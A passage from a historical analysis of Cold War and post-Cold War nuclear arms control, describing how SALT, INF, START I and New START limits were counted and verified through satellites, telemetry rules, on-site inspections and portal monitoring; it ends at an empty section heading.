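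Mobile launchers did not fit this approach. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they were hard to verify. The Soviet Union would not agree, so the American delegation declared unilaterally that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union had not accepted this statement and was not bound by it.

Old silos could also hold new missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that both sides could modernise their launchers within specific dimensions. The limit was an increase of 15 per cent, but the two governments disagreed about how to apply it. Because a silo's volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, making it 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to the volume, making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent (1.15² = 1.32), and doing both adds 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52).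 SALT II settled the disagreement by limiting the increase in volume to 32 per cent.

Defenders of the Interim Agreement's lopsided totals usually pointed out that it left out bombers, the number of warheads on each missile and warhead accuracy, and that the United States led in all three. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points from the month of the signing, added that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and, without the freeze, could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The United States had no submarine-missile programme that could add to its fleet before 1978, so the freeze stopped Soviet construction but blocked almost nothing that the United States planned to build.

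### The right to watch

Article XII of the ABM Treaty imposed three duties about monitoring, as did the Interim Agreement. Each party would use its national technical means to check compliance "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", would not interfere with the other's national technical means, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. The reference to international law meant that the first duty covered a satellite in orbit but not a spy plane in another country's airspace. Both governments had already tolerated spying from space, and the second duty made this a formal obligation. According to the Department of State, it would forbid a party to interfere with a satellite that was checking the treaty.

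The ban on concealment did not require either party to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but if workers put a new canopy over a row of silos, the other side could complain. The Soviet Union did complain when American crews put shelters over silos for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, during construction work. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather. A shelter built for that purpose looks the same from above as one built for secrecy, and SALT II later banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

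Such complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up by a memorandum of 21 December 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists records. The commission met in private, and either side could raise an activity that looked ambiguous and the other could volunteer information to explain it. The commission also worked out procedures for dismantling weapons.

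In one early case, in 1973, American analysts saw the Soviet Union digging silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile bases. Silos for new missiles would have broken the freeze. Soviet representatives in the commission said they were underground launch-control centres. American intelligence watched the work continue and eventually accepted this explanation, and the matter closed in 1977. An account republished by Russian Life (2008) claims that in every case the United States raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the concern. Critics were less convinced, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among alleged Soviet infractions. A silo built for a control centre might conceivably take a missile later, and the commission could only continue to raise questions about that possibility.

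### One warhead or ten

The biggest weakness of a limit on launchers was that a silo holding a MIRVed missile looks much like one holding a missile with a single warhead. American officials put the number of very large Soviet land-based missiles, which they called "heavy", at 313 in 1972 and at 308 in later talks. Arming each of 308 missiles with ten warheads instead of one would raise the number of warheads from 308 to 3,080 without changing any treaty total.

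The number of warheads on each Soviet heavy missile mattered because it determined how many of the 1,054 American land-based launchers those missiles could attack. With one warhead each, they could attack fewer than a third. With ten each, they could aim nearly three warheads at every launcher and leave more than a thousand other Soviet launchers unused.

The two governments had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970. The United States, which had been testing them for two years, proposed a ban that covered flight tests and required on-site inspection. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed a ban on making and deploying them that still allowed tests. It would not accept inspectors, and the United States could not have verified the Soviet proposal by satellite. A test ban would have been easier to check, since ships, radars and listening posts could observe missiles in flight, but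 it would have preserved the American lead.

Washington tried again in the spring of 1973. The Pentagon history describes an option, which Kissinger favoured, to stop both sides from putting MIRVs on land-based missiles. It would have left the United States with the 350 such missiles it already had and the Soviet Union with none, and Kissinger thought it carried little verification risk. He was probably right about verification, but Moscow had no reason to accept. The Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV that August. After that, a test ban could no longer keep the Soviet Union from acquiring the technology, and the negotiators had to find a way to count the missiles that carried MIRVs.

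### Vladivostok

Talks on a longer-lasting treaty began in November 1972. In approving the Interim Agreement, the Senate had attached an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state who objected to the agreement's unequal totals. The amendment urged the president to accept no future treaty that gave the United States lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Since a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, American negotiators had to secure equal limits.

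Deciding what to count in setting equal limits was harder. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, wanted to limit throw-weight, the total weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can deliver. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads, or bigger ones. Schlesinger told President Ford's National Security Council that the Soviet heavy missiles had about eight times the throw-weight of the newest Minuteman. He thought a large Soviet advantage in throw-weight would eventually put every American silo at risk, even if both sides had the same number of launchers. Kissinger preferred limits on launchers and MIRVed missiles, which he thought the Soviet Union might accept. Moscow rejected an American proposal for equal MIRVed throw-weight in the summer of 1974.

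Throw-weight was a better measure of the danger than the number of silos, but it was harder to verify. Almost anyone could count silos in a good photograph. Satellites could not measure throw-weight, so analysts had to calculate it from observations of test flights, with a margin of error.

Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and chose the simpler measure, a count of launchers and bombers. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev had wanted 2,400 for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, to compensate for British and French missiles, but he gave up that demand and the demand to count forward-based systems. Even Schlesinger was fairly satisfied. He told Ford that throw-weight limits would have been better, but that the agreement left the United States free to build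 larger missiles if it needed them.

### Missiles and aircraft that did not fit the categories

Ford and Brezhnev had expected a finished treaty in 1975. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) shows that by November of that year the draft had twenty articles and a separate protocol on verifying MIRVs. The remaining disputes lasted another three and a half years, and most of them involved things that satellites could detect but not classify.

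The Interim Agreement barred the parties from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but it defined neither "light" nor "heavy". The American delegation had proposed a definition based on size, but the Soviet delegation refused it, and Washington settled for a unilateral statement. The Soviet Union then developed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the SS-11 it replaced, and put it in SS-11 silos. The director of the CIA estimated that the SS-19 had twice the throw-weight of the SS-11, while Schlesinger put it at three or four times. The Heritage Foundation later argued that such loose terms protected weapons the Soviet Union was developing or about to test. Because the parties had not agreed on a definition, the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, but it defeated the purpose American officials thought the agreement had.

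Kissinger pointed out in 1974 that the Soviet Union had to modify its silos for the new missile and that American satellites could see the work, which he called an intelligence advantage. Schlesinger answered that it might be, but that the missiles were still a strategic disadvantage. It is hard to disagree with Schlesinger, because accurate monitoring of an activity that the treaty permits gives a government information but no grounds for complaint.

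SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed when they signed. That missile was the SS-19, which therefore counted as light. The Soviet side had proposed a limit on launch-weight alone, but Schlesinger had warned that better fuel would then let a "light" missile carry 12,000 pounds. Ford believed he had secured the throw-weight limit by accepting a range limit on some American cruise missiles. Donald Rumsfeld, who succeeded Schlesinger as defence secretary, was amazed to learn of the trade.

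The Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire caused more anger. Soviet planners apparently intended this medium-range aircraft for targets in Europe, in Asia and at sea, but it could reach the United States if it flew one way or refuelled in the air. American negotiators wanted to count it under the ceiling of 2,400. Brezhnev was personally offended that they would not accept his word, and Kissinger reported that Brezhnev "exploded" over it when he met Ford in Helsinki in July 1975. The Pentagon itself had concluded that Backfire was best suited to regional missions. The United States also had a medium bomber with similar performance, the FB-111, so insisting on counting Backfire risked reopening the argument over forward-based aircraft.

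Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, were an American strength. A cruise missile's range is very hard to judge from outside, since it depends partly on how much fuel the missile carries, and the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Dobrynin told Kissinger in August 1975 that Moscow could not accept an agreement that gave the United States "11,000 free warheads" on aircraft. American officials tried to trade limits on cruise missiles for limits on the Soviet Backfire bomber. In January 1976 the Pentagon backed a proposal that would have counted ships carrying long-range cruise missiles towards the limit on MIRVs. Two weeks later an admiral told Ford that the Navy had no programme to put such missiles on surface ships. "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today," Ford replied. The talks stalled for the rest of his presidency.

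### The deep cuts of March 1977

President Carter wanted a bolder treaty than the one he inherited. In March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a new proposal to Moscow. It would have cut the total from 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000, MIRVed missiles from 1,320 to between 1,100 and 1,200, and the Soviet heavy missiles from 308 to 150. It would also have limited each side to 550 MIRVed land-based missiles. Vance carried a fallback proposal to sign the Vladivostok terms and leave Backfire and cruise missiles for later negotiations.

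Brezhnev rejected both within days. The American proposal was better arms control than the Vladivostok terms because it would have reduced the weapons most useful for a first strike. But 550 was exactly the number of MIRVed land-based missiles the United States already had, while the Soviet Union was still deploying its own. Moscow would have had to destroy half of its heaviest missiles, while Washington would mainly have given up weapons it had not yet built. Brezhnev had also worked to win support at home for the Vladivostok figures, and Carter had talked publicly about deep cuts before the Soviet leadership had considered them. The negotiators returned to the Vladivostok figures and worked out lower limits from there.

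### SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty set a series of nested limits. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists these limits and the forces that each government declared that day. The totals below are sums of the declared categories.

| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
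|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles only | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles | 820 | 550 | 608 |

SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250 launchers or bombers, but its lower ceilings on particular types of weapon left room for growth. The Soviet Union was steadily adding land-based MIRVed missiles, from 576 in November 1978 to 608 by the following June, and the treaty would have allowed 212 more.

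The declarations were an advance on SALT I, in which the parties had worked from American estimates of Soviet forces. The Soviet government had now put its own figures in an agreed data base, which the consultative commission would update at each regular session. American analysts could compare those figures with satellite observations.

The negotiators used flight tests, which each side could observe, to decide which missiles counted as MIRVed. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full with its agreed statements, treats a missile as MIRVed if its type has ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if the same type has also flown with one. All launchers of a type tested for such missiles count too. The rule overcounts by design. The Soviet Union had single-warhead versions of its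 newest heavy missile, the SS-18, and had argued against counting them as MIRVed. It could keep them, but each counted toward the MIRV ceiling. In return, neither government had to guess how many warheads a particular missile carried. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for old single-warhead missiles looked too much like those for new MIRVed ones, so the parties agreed to count every launcher there as MIRVed.

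The treaty also barred each side from testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in tests. The limit was ten for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. A side could have cheated by practising the manoeuvres for releasing extra warheads without releasing any, so the treaty counted those manoeuvres towards the limit. The 308 heavy missiles could therefore carry at most 3,080 warheads. If the Soviet Union filled the rest of its 820 places with SS-19s, they could carry another 3,072, for a total of 6,152.

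An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limits only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible from the outside that prevented it from doing a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 tanker aircraft in this way. Each American bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as one toward the 1,320 ceiling, and a separate rule limited how many missiles such bombers could carry.

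A protocol due to run until the end of 1981 banned the deployment of mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union also promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, an intercontinental missile suited to mobile launchers, or to produce its third stage. The SS-20, a mobile missile for targets in Europe and Asia, used the first two stages of the SS-16, so the Soviet Union might have been able to convert SS-20s into intercontinental missiles with a secret stock of third stages.

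The Backfire bomber stayed outside the treaty. Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, by refuelling or otherwise, and would not raise its rate of production. He confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. Analysts could follow production reasonably well, but the promise about range was harder to check because it depended partly on how pilots flew the aircraft.

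### Encrypted telemetry

Checking several of these rules required more than photographs. A missile's telemetry includes readings of its acceleration, its fuel consumption and when its stages separate. An outsider who can read these signals can estimate the missile's weight, its payload and the number of release manoeuvres it makes. SALT II let each side introduce one new type of light land-based missile, and counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than five per cent. Photographs could help analysts measure the length, but analysts needed telemetry to estimate the weights, and their estimates had to be accurate to within a few per cent to tell a permitted modification from a violation.

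In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry. American negotiators wanted this to stop, but Soviet negotiators maintained that much of the data had nothing to do with the treaty and that they were entitled to protect it. The argument continued into the last months of the talks. It became more urgent early in 1979, when the revolution in Iran deprived the United States of the listening posts it had used to track launches at the main Soviet test range.

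The compromise allowed encryption in general and banned it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". This rule was difficult to apply. If the United States intercepted signals from a missile test and could not read half the channels, it could not prove that those channels contained the throw-weight. The Soviet Union could settle the question only by revealing what it had chosen to hide. The treaty did not list which measurements had to stay unencrypted, perhaps because such a list would have told Soviet engineers which signals American analysts used. Compliance with a full ban on encryption would have been easier to judge, since an observer can usually tell that a signal is encrypted without knowing what is in it.

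### For and against

Paul Nitze, who served on the American delegation until 1974 and later defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, was among the most effective opponents of SALT II. He and Jackson argued that the treaty gave the two sides equality in the things that mattered less. It allowed the Soviet Union 308 modern heavy missiles and the United States none. With those alone, Moscow might destroy most of the American land-based force while keeping the rest of its own in reserve. An American president would then have to choose between giving in and using the surviving submarines to attack Soviet cities, which would lead the Soviet Union to destroy American cities. Nitze argued that even if Soviet leaders would never launch such an attack, both governments knew its likely result, and that knowledge would influence how each behaved in a crisis.

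The critics also thought that negotiators had let the capabilities of satellites determine which weapons limits they set. The treaty limited launchers because they were easy to count, while throw-weight grew. This criticism has considerable merit, but the limits the critics preferred would have required more reliable telemetry or on-site inspection, and Moscow offered neither in the 1970s.

Defenders of SALT II doubted that the threat to land-based missiles was so dangerous. In 1973 Kissinger had asked what difference it made if those missiles were vulnerable, provided that bombers and submarines were not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had judged in 1972 that a successful first strike on Minuteman would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", based on the reliability and accuracy of the SS-9, the Soviet heavy missile of the time, and on the effects of the atmosphere on its warheads. Soviet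 missiles later improved. Defenders also pointed out that the SS-18 was powerful enough to carry more than ten warheads, and that only SALT II stopped the Soviet Union from adding them. Without the treaty, Moscow could also encrypt all its telemetry and build as many launchers as it liked.

The defenders had the stronger case in this last argument. Nearly everything that worried Nitze would be worse without the treaty, unless, as many opponents hoped, its defeat persuaded the United States to build more weapons or the Soviet Union to accept better terms. But the treaty did not remove the threat to American silos, and it allowed 3,080 warheads on the heavy missiles alone, a strangely high limit.

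The Senate never voted on SALT II. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Carter and then Reagan still agreed to keep to its terms as long as Moscow did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* dates the end of this formal observance to 1986. Because the treaty never entered into force, the Soviet Union did not have to make the cut to 2,250.

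## INF, START and inspectors on each other's bases, 1981–2010

When SALT II lapsed in the mid-1980s, no American inspector had ever visited a Soviet missile base under a treaty. In the summer of 1988, American teams inspected 129 Soviet missile sites in 60 days. The INF Treaty, which allowed these inspections, covered ground-launched missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. SALT had not covered these weapons.

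### The zero option

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles had one warhead each, sat at fixed sites and took a long time to fuel, so NATO had some hope of destroying them before launch. The SS-20 had three warheads and a mobile launcher. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) note in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that the United States had no similar missile, deployed or planned. In December 1979 NATO adopted a "dual-track" policy. The United States would prepare to put its own new missiles, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, in five European countries while offering to negotiate.

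Talks opened in November 1981 with President Reagan's "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its existing intermediate-range missiles and the United States would cancel its planned deployment. According to Bohlen and colleagues, all former American officials, neither side seriously considered complete elimination at first, and NATO's stated aim was for both sides to have the same number of missiles, as low as possible. The Soviet government apparently hoped that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without a treaty. When the first American missiles arrived at the end of 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

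In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and provisionally agreed to remove these missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. The agreement failed because Gorbachev tied it to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for missile defences based partly in space. In February 1987 the Soviet leadership agreed to settle the issue of intermediate-range missiles separately.

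Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the remaining obstacles were removed quickly. In April Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that he would also eliminate shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz was not authorised to accept. The offer included the new SS-23, although Soviet officials put its range at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's eventual minimum of 500. The Soviet Union later destroyed 239 of them. In July Gorbachev formally gave up the missiles in Asia as well, which removed the need for the 100 remaining warheads. West Germany's own Pershing missiles held up the talks until Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in late August to scrap them, although a State Department history, *Milestones*, treats NATO's approval that summer as removing the last major obstacle.

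### Washington asks for less

American negotiators presented an inspection plan in March 1987 that proposed inspections at any time and place. It also included "inspection and a permanent presence" at key installations, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact* reported at the time. Moscow accepted the principle, which surprised the Americans after four decades of Soviet objections to foreign inspectors. The National Security Archive reports that Gorbachev offered Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was prepared for. In April, Soviet negotiators put on-site inspections into their own draft treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*.

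A recollection of the talks in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) claims that substantial parts of the Reagan administration did not want any treaty that Moscow might accept, and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic. Its hypothetical example is Soviet inspectors rummaging through the White House basement.

Others sincerely wanted a watertight system but could not finish designing one. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), a participant recalls that whenever the American team closed a loophole, its own members found a way around the new rule. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, because of what the proposal would by then have let the Soviets do. Every right the Americans wrote for themselves also applied to Soviet inspectors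 in the United States.

In August 1987 the United States scaled back its verification demands for the INF treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported officials' explanation that Gorbachev had accepted a total ban, which was easier to police than a treaty that left each side 100 warheads. Time called the turnaround "extraordinary" for Reagan, who had attacked SALT II for its weak verification.

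The official explanation is sound but incomplete. If a treaty permits some missiles, an inspector who finds one has to work out whether it is allowed, and the owner can lawfully keep the factories, test flights and trained crews that a secret force would need. Under a total ban, any missile found after the deadline is a violation. Reagan had also overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads. Because the ban covered the missiles regardless of warhead, nobody had to establish whether a particular warhead was nuclear.

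The final treaty confined inspectors to listed facilities and the sites where the missiles were destroyed. Washington gave up the right to search undeclared places, probably because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet visitors. The total ban on the missiles does not explain this decision, since a government that cheated would hardly hide its missiles at a listed site.

### Counting the missiles and watching them burn

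Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. Each side had 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*.

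Each government first declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them. In baseline inspections, the other side's inspectors then counted what they found at each site and compared it with the declaration. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 visits to cover the 129 Soviet sites, including 79 missile bases, 12 repair facilities and 8 places for destroying missiles. Some of the Soviet sites were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and both superpowers had needed separate agreements with the allies that hosted their missiles. Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites.

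After the baseline inspections, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years. A team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The host had nine hours to get the team there, which is enough time to move a few vehicles but probably not to empty a missile base without a satellite or a guard detecting it. Teams also made close-out inspections to confirm that a base had stopped its missile work.

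At the elimination sites, inspectors watched crews burn or blow up the rocket motors, crush the casings and cut up the launchers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Before a missile was destroyed, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system, so the treaty did not eliminate any nuclear explosives. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by the early 1990s the American On-Site Inspection Agency had carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams.

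### The factory gates

Counting missiles at bases could not show whether a factory was making more. The treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other's country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where workers had assembled the SS-20. The Soviet team went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both teams arrived in July 1988 and monitored the plants for 13 years.

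The inspectors stayed outside the production halls. They monitored the exits and could patrol the perimeter, and any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to stop for them. This arrangement, known as portal monitoring, protected most of the factory's secrets because the inspectors learned what came out but very little about how workers made it.

The Americans had the harder job because Votkinsk still made other missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. One was the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty allowed. Its first stage looked like the SS-20's from the outside, and the missile left the plant sealed in a long canister. The inspectors could measure the canister, have a few opened each year, and eventually X-ray part of the missile inside.

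Monitoring at Votkinsk could not rule out a secret assembly line elsewhere or missiles hidden before July 1988, but it limited the Soviet Union to those two ways of cheating. A second plant would have been expensive and hard to hide from satellites. Hidden missiles would have become less reliable each year without test flights, which the treaty also banned.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The same resemblance complicated inspections at the missile bases. The Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and a canister there could in theory have held a banned SS-20. Opening every canister would have been slow and would have exposed a modern weapon that the treaty allowed.

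The solution was to measure neutrons, which the plutonium in a nuclear warhead constantly emits in small numbers. Some pass through the missile and its canister. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the neutron count along the canister followed a different pattern for each missile. Technicians first took reference measurements from a real missile of each type. Inspectors at a base could then hold a detector at set points beside a closed canister and compare the counts.

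In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this equipment as an example of creative verification that caused little disruption. They describe the two missiles as "externally identical", which overstates the likeness. A visual check was inadequate because the first stages looked similar and were enclosed in canisters. The host could tolerate a simple neutron count because it revealed much less about a warhead's design than an X-ray would have. The test worked because the banned and permitted missiles happened to differ in something inspectors could measure from outside. If the SS-25 had also carried three similar warheads, a neutron count might have been useless.

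The treaty also used satellites to address this problem. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the sliding roofs of the garages at an SS-25 base and drive the launchers into view of the satellites.

### START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) covered the long-range weapons that SALT had limited and took far longer than the INF talks. Negotiations began in 1982, broke off with the 1983 walkout and ended when President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. Mayhew and colleagues call its verification system by far the most detailed up to that time. The inspection protocol alone had 74 pages.

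| What counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers (delivery vehicles) | 1,600 |
| Accountable warheads on all of them | 6,000 |
| Accountable warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Accountable warheads on heavy missiles | 1,540, on 154 missiles |
| Accountable warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |

The treaty's counting rules assigned each weapon a number of "accountable" warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. Each type of ballistic missile had an agreed number, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18, and inspectors could choose a missile and check that it carried no more than that.

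The counting rules for bombers were much looser. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry many bombs and short-range missiles. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, thought this was his side's biggest concession (*Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*). An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 bombers, although it could carry 20. A Soviet one counted as eight, for up to 180 bombers, although it could carry 16. At those maximums, the American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles that counted as 1,500 warheads, and the Soviet bombers 2,880 that counted as 1,440. Nazarkin remembers the Soviet maximum as 150 bombers, but the treaty's figure is 180.

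The delegations also had to decide which cruise missiles counted as long-range. Soviet negotiators wanted the SALT II threshold of 600 kilometres, which matched the range of their air defences. The Americans asked for 1,500 kilometres, then 1,000, then 800. By May 1990 the remaining 200-kilometre gap seemed likely to wreck the talks. The Soviet side knew that the United States was testing an 800-kilometre missile called Tacit Rainbow. A few hours before he left Moscow, Secretary of State James Baker promised that the missile would never carry a nuclear warhead, and the Soviets accepted his assurance in return for a 600-kilometre threshold. The United States later cancelled the missile.

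START I also settled the SALT II dispute over encrypted telemetry. Each side had to give the other full access to its missile flight-test data, with narrow exceptions, by broadcasting the signals unencrypted and handing over recordings. Analysts no longer had to show that a particular encrypted channel impeded verification. The parties also exchanged detailed data on their forces, notified each other of movements, and monitored the gates of plants that assembled mobile missiles, including Votkinsk.

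Verifying limits on mobile missiles could conflict with keeping them safe from attack. A missile that moves is hard to destroy in a surprise strike, which makes it a good deterrent, but it is also hard to count. The United States at first wanted to ban such missiles. It then proposed keeping them in restricted areas of 25 square kilometres, with no more than 30 per cent away at once, while Moscow asked for 100 square kilometres and 50 per cent. In the final treaty, each restricted area covered only 5 square kilometres and held no more than ten missiles. The owner could disperse them over as much as 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, but had to notify the other side. The missiles were therefore easier to find in normal times, but an enemy would have to search a huge area once they dispersed.

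The parties agreed on almost no verification for sea-launched cruise missiles. The US Navy planned to put conventional missiles on about 100 submarines and 90 ships, and American negotiators argued that nobody could tell them from nuclear ones. The Soviet side proposed limiting both kinds and allowing them only on certain types of submarine, but the United States refused. The two governments settled for declaring each year how many nuclear missiles they planned to deploy, up to 880 each. These missiles fell outside the treaty's limits and were not inspected.

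### Whose idea of stability?

In START I's preamble, both parties state an interest in "strategic stability". In Schelling and Halperin's terms, that meant each side could survive an attack and strike back. Many scholars have read START I as a US-Soviet agreement on some version of that idea. Cameron disagrees in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations kept the phrase but changed its meaning. They treated the Soviet Union's heavy land-based missiles as the main danger, and accurate new American weapons, and even missile defences, as stabilising. Cameron uses American and Soviet records to compare the two sides' positions when talks resumed in 1985 with the outcome in 1991.

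| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Outcome, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to missile defences | None | New limits required | None |
| Heavy missiles | Restrict more than other weapons | No special restrictions | Cut by half, no new types |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Permit | Ban above 600 km | Permitted, and counted generously |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limit | Ban above 600 km | High limit outside the treaty, without verification |
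| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Permit | Permitted, with restrictions |

Cameron counts three of these as American wins, the sea-launched missiles as a compromise tilted towards Washington, and the mobile missiles as a Soviet win. Internal records support his view that the bargaining was one-sided. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." A Soviet analysis predicted that the American sublimits would destroy the structure of Soviet forces at great expense and leave the American structure intact. Crowe also doubted that he could explain the Soviet concession on bombers. American officials expected that the United States could deploy about 9,500 warheads under the nominal limit of 6,000, and the Soviet Union about 7,000. A Soviet estimate put the figures closer together, at 8,336 and 7,380.

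However, his scoring measures each side against its opening demands, and negotiators often open with demands they don't expect to win. Moscow probably never had much chance of banning all long-range cruise missiles, so it gave up less by dropping that demand than the table suggests. The table also hides American concessions. According to Nazarkin, Washington at first wanted to count all the cruise missiles on a bomber as a single warhead. It ended up counting them as ten, and it also gave way on range.

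Heavy missiles also fit the argument poorly, because a silo holding ten warheads is both a tempting target and a dangerous weapon, and Schelling and Halperin's reasoning would favour cutting it too. Cameron accepts this but objects that the treaty singled out the SS-18 while leaving the United States free to improve the accuracy of its submarine missiles, which threatened Soviet silos. The objection is fair, but experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry also wanted fewer vulnerable silo missiles and more mobile ones. The treaty gave them both, and the mobile missiles suited the older idea of stability well.

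START I was a lopsided compromise. Cameron himself concludes that talk of stability had no significant independent effect on the outcome, and that the United States won most of the arguments because it could hold out longer. His evidence shows unequal bargaining power more clearly than it shows that the idea of stability prevailed. The imbalance did not make the treaty hard to verify, since the inspections, data exchanges and telemetry rules applied to both sides. But the inspections did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles at all, and the United States had an advantage in those weapons that it wanted to keep.

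### From START II to New START

START II, signed in 1993, would have banned all heavy land-based missiles and all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but still allowed multiple warheads on submarine missiles. It never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Moscow Treaty of that year set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but added no inspections. START I inspections ended when that treaty expired in December 2009.

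Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had assigned a fixed number to each missile type. The new method was more accurate but required a different kind of inspection. At a Russian base with 40 missiles, for example, the hosts told the arriving American team how many warheads were on each one. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the crew opened its nose or removed the front section. A cover hid the details of the warheads, but the inspectors could still count the shapes underneath. If the hosts had declared four warheads and the inspectors counted six shapes, the hosts had to explain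 the difference. They could declare some of the objects non-nuclear, and the inspectors could check that claim with a neutron detector.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, so an inspector could compare a weapon with its history in the data exchange. The parties updated the full data twice a year and sent notifications in between.

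In other ways New START required less than START I. Each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried. The Americans no longer monitored the gate at Votkinsk, but were instead notified when a new missile left the plant. Telemetry exchanges covered at most five test flights a year, partly because the treaty had no throw-weight limit to verify. This system operated, with interruptions, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

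### What 18 inspections can find

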